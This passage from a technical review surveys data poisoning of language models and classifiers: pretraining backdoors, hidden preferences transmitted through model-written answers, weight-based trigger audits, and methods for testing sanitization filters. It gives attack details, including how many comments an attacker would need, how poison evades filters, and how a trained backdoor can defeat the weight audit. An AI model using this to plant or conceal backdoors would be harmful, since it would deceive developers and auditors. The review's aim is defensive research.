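| Spectral signatures: distance between clean and poisoned averages needed for the guarantee | 24.5σ | About 2,500σ |
| Random base set of 1,000: chance that all are clean | Less than 1 in 20,000 | About 99.9% |
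| Partition voting: models needed to cover all the poison | At least 1,000, with 50 messages each | At least 500, with 520,000 documents each |

Rare poison undermines defences that need poison to make up a noticeable share of the data, but it also makes a random base set much safer. A random sample would be clean enough for many defences that need clean data if the developer could be sure that only 250 documents were poisoned, but an attacker could add more, and there may be several attackers.

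Voting also benefits from more data when the amount of poison stays constant. Each of the 500 models would train on about 520 million tokens, which suits a model with 26 million parameters under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A vote among them could guarantee some answers against the poison, but the developer wanted a single model with 13 billion parameters.

A detector might not have to find every poisoned document. If 100 poisoned documents are too few for the attack to work, catching 60% of 250 would be enough to stop it, and a developer with 260 million documents can tolerate many false alarms. But if the attacker plants 2,500, the detector must catch 96% of them. If each comment has a 4% chance of getting a poisoned page into the training set, an attacker would need about 6,300 comments for 250 pages and about 63,000 for 2,500. Automated posting makes even the larger number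 feasible.

The figure of 250 may not apply to comments, though. The poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words has about 50. It would take more than 8,000 such comments to supply the same number of poisoned tokens. Filtering or rewriting might also remove the gibberish.

The backdoors were simple. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses that producing gibberish differs from accessing a memory or stealing data, and that frontier models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. The result makes such an attack more plausible, but it does not show that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complicated harmful behaviour.

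Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant. In their experiments, further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed into the data. In the comment experiments, fine-tuning removed most of the bias from the larger models. For the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, the lowest poisoning rate shifted preferences by 11.2 percentage points before fine-tuning and 2.3 points afterwards. A backdoor might last longer than this kind of bias, because ordinary fine-tuning examples rarely contain its trigger.

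### Poison in model-written text

Developers often fine-tune one model on answers written by another, because this is cheaper than paying people to write them. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that such answers can pass on traits unrelated to their content. For example, a model trained on strings of random numbers from another model with a preference for owls developed the same preference. The effect seemed to require both models to start from the same base, and it almost disappeared when one came from a different family.

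Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, report a related attack that works between model families. They had a "teacher" model with a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom write short answers to a standard set of 52,000 questions and instructions. They discarded answers that referred to the preferred subject and trained various "student" models on the rest. One of the remaining answers correctly converts 15 °C to 59 °F. Each such answer, taken alone, could have come from a model with no hidden preference, so filtering them poses much the same problem as filtering the hats pasted onto cats.

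The table shows how often GPT-4.1, trained on answers from the model Gemma 3, named the preferred subject when asked for a favourite in the relevant category. Models trained on clean answers almost never did. The "informed filter" is a language model that received a description of the attack, its target and some examples.

| Preferred subject | A random 10% of answers removed | Informed filter | Every answer paraphrased |
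|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Each figure comes from 50 questions, so small differences mean little. Paraphrasing sometimes did more than Draganov and colleagues suggest when they call the reductions marginal. In a smaller version of GPT-4.1, it cut mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24%.

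The attack survived ten data-level defences, as well as the random removal in the table, which serves as a control. No word-frequency or language-model filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned answers. The same kinds of filter caught every poisoned sample in several other attacks, so bad design alone doesn't explain the failure. A classifier trained on actual poisoned examples stopped only the preference for Stalin.

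Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE also failed, but this is weaker evidence against them, because every answer was poisoned and there was no clean group to separate out. In another experiment, half of the 50,000 samples were clean and a mention of Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism. This backdoor survived both the informed filter and paraphrasing, which strengthens the case against those two defences.

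The attack's strength depended on the share of poisoned samples rather than their number, unlike that of the backdoors Souly and colleagues tested. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked about as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. A few hundred such answers scattered across the web would therefore probably have little effect. The danger is greater for a developer that downloads a complete set of model-written answers, because one dishonest supplier could have poisoned all of it. The developer should be able to weaken the attack by mixing in answers from other sources, which would be easier with records of which model wrote each answer.

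The strength of the effect also varied in ways that are hard to predict. After training on the same set of answers, one student showed the preference for Reagan in 96% of its replies and another in 6%. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations between subjects and ways of writing during pretraining, but they haven't identified the wording responsible. They also didn't test whether people who read many of the answers together would notice a pattern.

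### Auditing the trained model

If filters can't find the poison, the developer can examine the trained model instead. Draganov and colleagues tried this with Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the suspect model and another judges the conversation. Petri's scores hardly differed between poisoned models and a clean one. Asking directly about the model's favourite things worked better, and the judge model flagged every test of a model with a constant preference for Reagan. But it also flagged 30% of tests of the clean model, and the direct questions worked much less well when the preference needed a trigger.

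An audit of the model's weights avoids having to guess the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, proposes one for fine-tuned models. The idea is that learning to respond to a particular token changes the early layers unusually strongly for that token. For each token *k*, the audit calculates

$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}, \qquad \sigma(k) = \|\Delta W\, x(k)\|.$$

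Here ΔW is the difference between the suspect model's weights and those of a clean fine-tuned reference model, and *x*(*k*) is the base model's internal representation of the token. The length σ, averaged over related weight matrices, measures how much the difference affects the token. The mean μ and standard deviation *s* come from the same comparison between pairs of clean models.

Suppose, with invented figures, that σ for the word "the" averages 5.0 across clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. For "ledger", the average is 2.0 and the standard deviation 0.1. In the suspect model, σ is 5.5 for "the" and 2.8 for "ledger". "The" has the higher raw value, but its *z* is only 1, compared with 8 for "ledger". Comparing with clean models is essential because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the task. The raw values of two unrelated clean models had a correlation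 of 0.78.

Khilar tested the audit on models that agreed with a user's wrong answer whenever a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came first. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two kinds of small model, the top candidate was part of the trigger phrase. The audit can also report whether a model has a backdoor, by checking whether the model's highest *z* exceeds the highest value found in clean reference models. At first, this check wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller update steps than the reference models. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, the check flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoor in that test. Six models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, because even a check with a true rate of 39% would have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

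The audit requires a trusted base model, a clean reference and at least five other clean fine-tuned models. The clean fine-tuning doesn't have to be for the same task, which makes this requirement easier to meet. In the main tests, each clean model learned from fewer than 1,400 short examples, which a developer's own staff could write.

The need for a trusted base model is a bigger problem. If the base picked up a backdoor from web text, the suspect model and all the clean models would inherit it, and subtracting their weights would largely cancel it out. The audit is therefore better suited to detecting poison in fine-tuning data than in pretraining data. It also searches for a trigger token, so it might miss a preference that is always present, as in the main *Phantom Transfer* experiments.

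An attacker who knew the formula could defeat the audit by training the model to keep σ low for the trigger. The backdoor still worked every time, and the audit's top candidate was wrong in every such test. This attack requires control of the training, which someone who only plants text in a data set does not have. Model size may be a more serious limit for a developer that trains its own model. None of the models in the main tests had more than 0.5 billion parameters, and Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

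Finding the trigger doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar reset every weight the audit had examined to its original value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. But a developer who has learned the word "ledger" from the audit can search the fine-tuning data for it, remove the suspicious examples and train again from the base model.

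## How to test a defence when no data can be trusted

The company can't measure how well a detector works on its own archive, so someone has to test it on other data. The tester takes a public collection of email that is clean as far as anyone knows, plants poison in it, and runs the defence as the company would have to run it. The tester knows what was planted, but the defence must not benefit from that knowledge. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to keep the tester's information separate from the defence's and to report both, so that readers can check for hidden advantages.

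### The procedure

1. Set aside a clean test set. Only the tester uses it, and only to score finished models.
2. Fix every setting of the defence before planting any poison, or let the defence choose its settings from the poisoned data by a stated rule. The nearest-neighbour defence, whose results depended heavily on K, shows why this matters.
3. Run the defence on the collection without any poison.
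4. Plant poison, varying the type of attack, the poisoning rate and the classes affected. Include clean-label attacks and rates well below 1%.
5. Take the defence's validation data from the poisoned collection, so that it contains poison too.
6. Design further attacks with full knowledge of the defence.
7. Retrain on whatever the defence keeps, several times with different random numbers. Report the attack success rate, the accuracy on the clean test set, the numbers of poisoned and clean samples removed, and the computing time.

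Step 5 can change the result even when there is little poison, because poisoned validation data favour a filter that has learned the attack. If 5 of 1,000 validation messages are spam that contains the Pascal quotation and is labelled ham, they can determine which of two otherwise equally good filters is chosen. Miller and colleagues add that an attacker might poison validation or test data just to make the owner's estimate of accuracy wrong. The tester should therefore report both the true accuracy and the accuracy the defender would have measured.

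### What a detection rate leaves out

Suppose that 250 of 50,000 messages are poisoned, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags about 238 poisoned messages and 2,488 clean ones, so only about one flagged message in eleven is poisoned. About 12 poisoned messages stay in the archive. The company couldn't infer from the 2,726 flags that an attack had happened, because a detector with a false positive rate of 5.45% would flag about as many messages in a clean archive.

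The detection rate doesn't show whether those 12 messages are enough to keep the backdoor working. To find out, the tester has to retrain the filter on the remaining messages and try the trigger.

*Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* did this with spectral signatures on CIFAR-10, removing 15% of the data each time. The attack success rate fell from 67% to 1% for a single-pixel trigger and from 100% to 2% for random noise blended into the image, but only from 93% to 89% for a small patch in the corner.

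*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) found similarly uneven results in malware detectors. Removing the most suspicious 5% of each class and retraining lowered the attack success rate in some cases, but no defence consistently stopped the attack. The poisoned samples were valid program files that looked much like normal ones to the detectors.

### What a defence does to a clean model

BackdoorBench, a public benchmark, scores a defence by how often the attack still works and by how much accuracy the poisoned model loses. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) show in *TARE* that the accuracy loss can mislead. They also ran each defence on a "never-poisoned twin", a model trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images (BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero). They used a twin only if the attack succeeded on it less than 5% of the time.

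In the tests with BadNets, seven of eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy, by between 0.13 percentage points for fine-tuning and 5.70 for I-BAU. The eighth, Anti-Backdoor Learning, ruined it. Li, Koren and colleagues had reported losses of at most 1.6 points for that method on unpoisoned data, so its behaviour may depend heavily on the implementation and settings. A company that wrongly suspects poisoning and applies one of these defences would lose accuracy with no benefit.

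The benchmark also contained a fault that made some defences appear not to reduce accuracy. For three of its sixteen attacks, training ends at epoch 100, just when the schedule would first lower the learning rate. The resulting models are less accurate than they could be, so a defence that trains them further appears to improve them. For an attack called WaNet, three defences based on further training raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points under this schedule, but lowered it by 0.78 when Xu and colleagues replaced the schedule. There was practically no backdoor to remove in either case. Of the 48 defence papers that Xu and colleagues read in full, two relied mainly on such results to claim that a defence did not reduce accuracy.

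Their tests also show how much a defence can benefit from test results that a defender wouldn't have. One defence, ANP, used the threshold that gave the best results when the benchmark measured attack success on the test set. When a rule that never saw the attack success rate set the threshold instead, the twin lost 6.44 points rather than 2.49. The drop also depends on how much clean data the defender has. With fine-pruning, the twin lost 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean data and 0.28 points when it had all of it, so the drops reported in two papers aren't comparable unless both state this amount.

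### Filters fixed from clean data and filters estimated from poisoned data

However many attacks a tester tries, someone may think of a better one. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) therefore calculates an approximate upper limit on the damage that any attack could do to a defender who removes outliers and then trains a simple classifier. It analyses two filters used together. The sphere filter removes samples that are too far from the average of their class. The slab filter does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class averages.

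Suppose that the attacker adds εn poisoned samples to n clean ones, and that F is the set of all possible samples that the filters accept. For any model θ, the limit is

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y),$$

where ℓ is the loss on a sample. The first term is the model's average loss on clean data, and the second is the most that poison could add. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the total for the trained model can't exceed U(θ) for any θ that the tester can find. Its loss on the clean data is only part of that total and stays below the same limit. If some model has an average clean loss of 0.03, for example, and no acceptable sample has a loss above 0.2, then poison equal to 30% of the clean data can't push the clean loss above 0.09.

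To find a low limit, the algorithm repeatedly picks the acceptable sample that the current model fits worst and adjusts the model to fit it better. The picked samples also form an attack, which shows how much of the possible damage an attacker could actually do. The limit is approximate because it assumes that the loss on new data is close to the loss on the clean training data, and that removing some clean outliers hardly affects the model.

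Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the filters the true class averages, which the attacker can't change. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, no attack they tried raised the error above 4% on handwritten 1s and 7s or on pictures of dogs and fish. The certified limits were 7% and 10%, respectively. But on IMDB reviews, poison equal to only 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain tens of thousands of different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive or negative, so the attacker has many ways to make poison that passes the filters.

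A real defender has to estimate the averages from the poisoned data, so the poison can move the filter. Suppose that 1,000 clean messages have an average of 0 on some feature, and that the filter accepts anything within 3 of the average. If the average is fixed at 0, the filter rejects any poison above 3. If the defender estimates it from all the messages, 300 poisoned messages at 3.9 raise it to 0.9, and the filter accepts them all. With only 30 poisoned messages, the attacker can't get them all accepted at a value above 3.09.

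In two or more dimensions, the attacker can also turn the slab by moving one class average sideways, which was much more damaging. When the filters were estimated from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish. With 5% poison or less, both data sets were still safe.

The company can only use filters estimated from data that may be poisoned, so a test with filters fixed from clean data would make its defence look much stronger than it is at high poisoning rates. The company also couldn't calculate the limit for its own archive, because the calculation needs the clean data. Steinhardt and colleagues intend the calculation for the design stage, when a tester can compare filters on data sets known to be clean.

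### Attacks that pass five filters

The same three researchers, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, later designed attacks to pass five filters, all estimated from the poisoned data, in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). Two were the sphere and slab filters. The other three remove, respectively, samples far from their nearest neighbours, samples that a trained model fits badly, and samples that don't follow the main directions of variation. Each filter removed 5% of every class.

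The attacks put the poison in a few tight clusters. A poisoned message then has close neighbours, so its position does not look unusual, and the model tends to fit the whole cluster, so its loss does not look unusual either. Koh and colleagues prove that for two common linear classifiers the attacker needs only two distinct poisoned samples, one in each class, if the filter is fixed and the region it accepts in each class is convex. Small random changes to the copies prevent a defender from removing them by deleting duplicates.

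Their fastest attack starts by choosing a bad model, which they call the decoy, and then looks for poison that would make training produce it. Leaving out the usual penalty on large parameters, training stops at the decoy if the gradients cancel there:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} \nabla \ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}}; x, y) + \sum_{\text{poison}} \nabla \ell(\theta_{\text{decoy}}; x, y) = 0.$$

The clean samples push the model away from the decoy, so the poison has to push back equally hard from inside the region that the filters accept. The KKT attack is named after the conditions that require this balance. It reached 17% error on a set of Enron emails in 27 seconds, while the "influence" attack, which improves the poison step by step, took 286 minutes. A third attack, "min-max", repeatedly adds the sample that the current model fits worst, choosing only from samples that the filters accept and the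 decoy fits well.

On the Enron emails, poison equal to 3% of the clean data, or about 124 messages, raised the spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. On the IMDB reviews, the same proportion of poison raised the error from 12% to 29%. These figures are for the data filter that worked best against each attack. Older attacks, which were designed without considering the data filters, all failed.

Miller and colleagues objected that the attacker had used the same test set on which Koh and colleagues measured the damage, which makes the attack look stronger than it would be on new mail. They suggested that the attacker use the clean training set instead. The 2021 version of Koh and colleagues' paper includes this test.

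| Attack on the Enron filter (error without poison: 3%) | Error if the attacker knows the test set | Error if the attacker knows only the clean training set |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| KKT | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 19.0% |

The objection was justified, because knowledge of the test set accounted for about half of the damage from the influence attack, about a third of the damage from one of the other two attacks, and about a quarter from the other. But the filters still failed in the fairer test, where the strongest attack multiplied the error by more than six.

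The attacker in that test still has every clean training message, which an outsider poisoning the company's archive would not have. Koh and colleagues argue that a defender should plan for such an attacker, and they expect that a similar set of messages would serve the attacker almost as well. The attacker also needs a good idea of how the defender trains. When the defender used a different loss function or went through the data only once, the filter that removes badly fitted samples prevented much of the damage. All the classifiers were linear, and Koh and colleagues leave open how well the attacks would work on neural networks.

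Koh and colleagues broke step 2 of the procedure in one respect, by using clean data to set the penalty on large parameters. They acknowledge that a real defender couldn't do this. They still tested the filters much harder than Li and colleagues tested their mixture method, where the adaptive attacker only chose which existing messages to mislabel.

### Several attackers at once

If one spammer can reach an archive, others probably can too. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* put seven backdoor attacks into CIFAR-10 at the same time and six into a set of traffic sign images, each with its own target class. The attacks poisoned about 8% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the traffic sign images. The networks learned all the backdoors fairly well, and their accuracy on clean images hardly fell.

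One attack could also make another more effective. On the traffic signs, the single-pixel trigger worked 1% of the time on its own and more than 90% of the time alongside the other attacks. The paper suggests that a patch trigger in the same corner had made the network more sensitive to that corner. A tester who tried only the single-pixel attack would have dismissed it as ineffective.

Existing defences left an average attack success rate of 64% on CIFAR-10 and 84% on the traffic signs. Some rely on there being only one attack. Neural Cleanse, for example, looks for a class with an unusually small reconstructed trigger, and no class stands out if many have small triggers.

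The paper's own defence, BaDLoss, reduced the averages to 8% and 10%. It records how the loss on each training image changes over 30 epochs, compares this with the same record for known clean images, and discards the 40% of the data that differ most. The model learns some backdoors faster than clean images and others more slowly, and this comparison can catch both. But BaDLoss needs 250 guaranteed clean images, so it doesn't work in the embedded scenario. It also discards at least 16,000 clean images out of 50,000. In tests with one attack at a time, average accuracy fell from 92% to 85%.

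The researchers handled settings more carefully than most, tuning every defence on CIFAR-10 and then using it unchanged on the traffic signs. With one attack at a time, the average attack success rate after BaDLoss was 4% on CIFAR-10 but 33% on the signs. After Neural Cleanse, it was 56% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on the signs. Settings and rankings from a public collection of email may therefore not carry over to the company's archive.

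The company could check by planting its own poison, with a trigger it has invented, in a copy of the archive. It would know the true positive rate for that poison, and it could try the trigger on spam that an employee has read. This would show how well the defence works on the company's real mail, but a good result wouldn't prove that the defence removes poison planted by someone else. Older poison in the archive could also strengthen or weaken the planted attack, as the other triggers did for the single pixel.

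### Benchmarks that withhold clean data

Most published tests don't follow the procedure above. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Researchers tested more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. They rarely used clean-label attacks and almost never adaptive ones. They seldom reported how much computation a defence needed or what it did when there was no attack. Fewer than 5% of the defences acted on the data before training, which is where a company with an archive it doesn't trust would want to start.

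Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own and found that results on easy data sets didn't carry over to harder ones. Their study is useful for comparing attacks, networks and data sets, but they assume that the defender has a clean holdout set and a trusted set of harmless samples, which they call a standard assumption in the field. In the BackdoorBench tests, Xu and colleagues also give defences a limited amount of clean data.

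*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* comes closer, because it tests the method for separating out probably clean samples together with the defence that uses them, as the company would have to do. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues compared several regression defences, of which only DUTI needs trusted data. They marked DUTI with a dashed line in their graphs, so readers can see which results an embedded defender could not achieve.

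Of these recent studies, Zhao and Wressnegger's comparison comes closest to testing the embedded scenario. All five defences they compare, including their own HARVEY, work without a clean reference set, and they also tested HARVEY against an adaptive attack. Their clean-label attack poisoned half of the target class in CIFAR-10 and all of it in Tiny ImageNet. The other five attacks all used a poisoning rate of 10%, so the comparison can't show which defence would suit an archive with much less poison.
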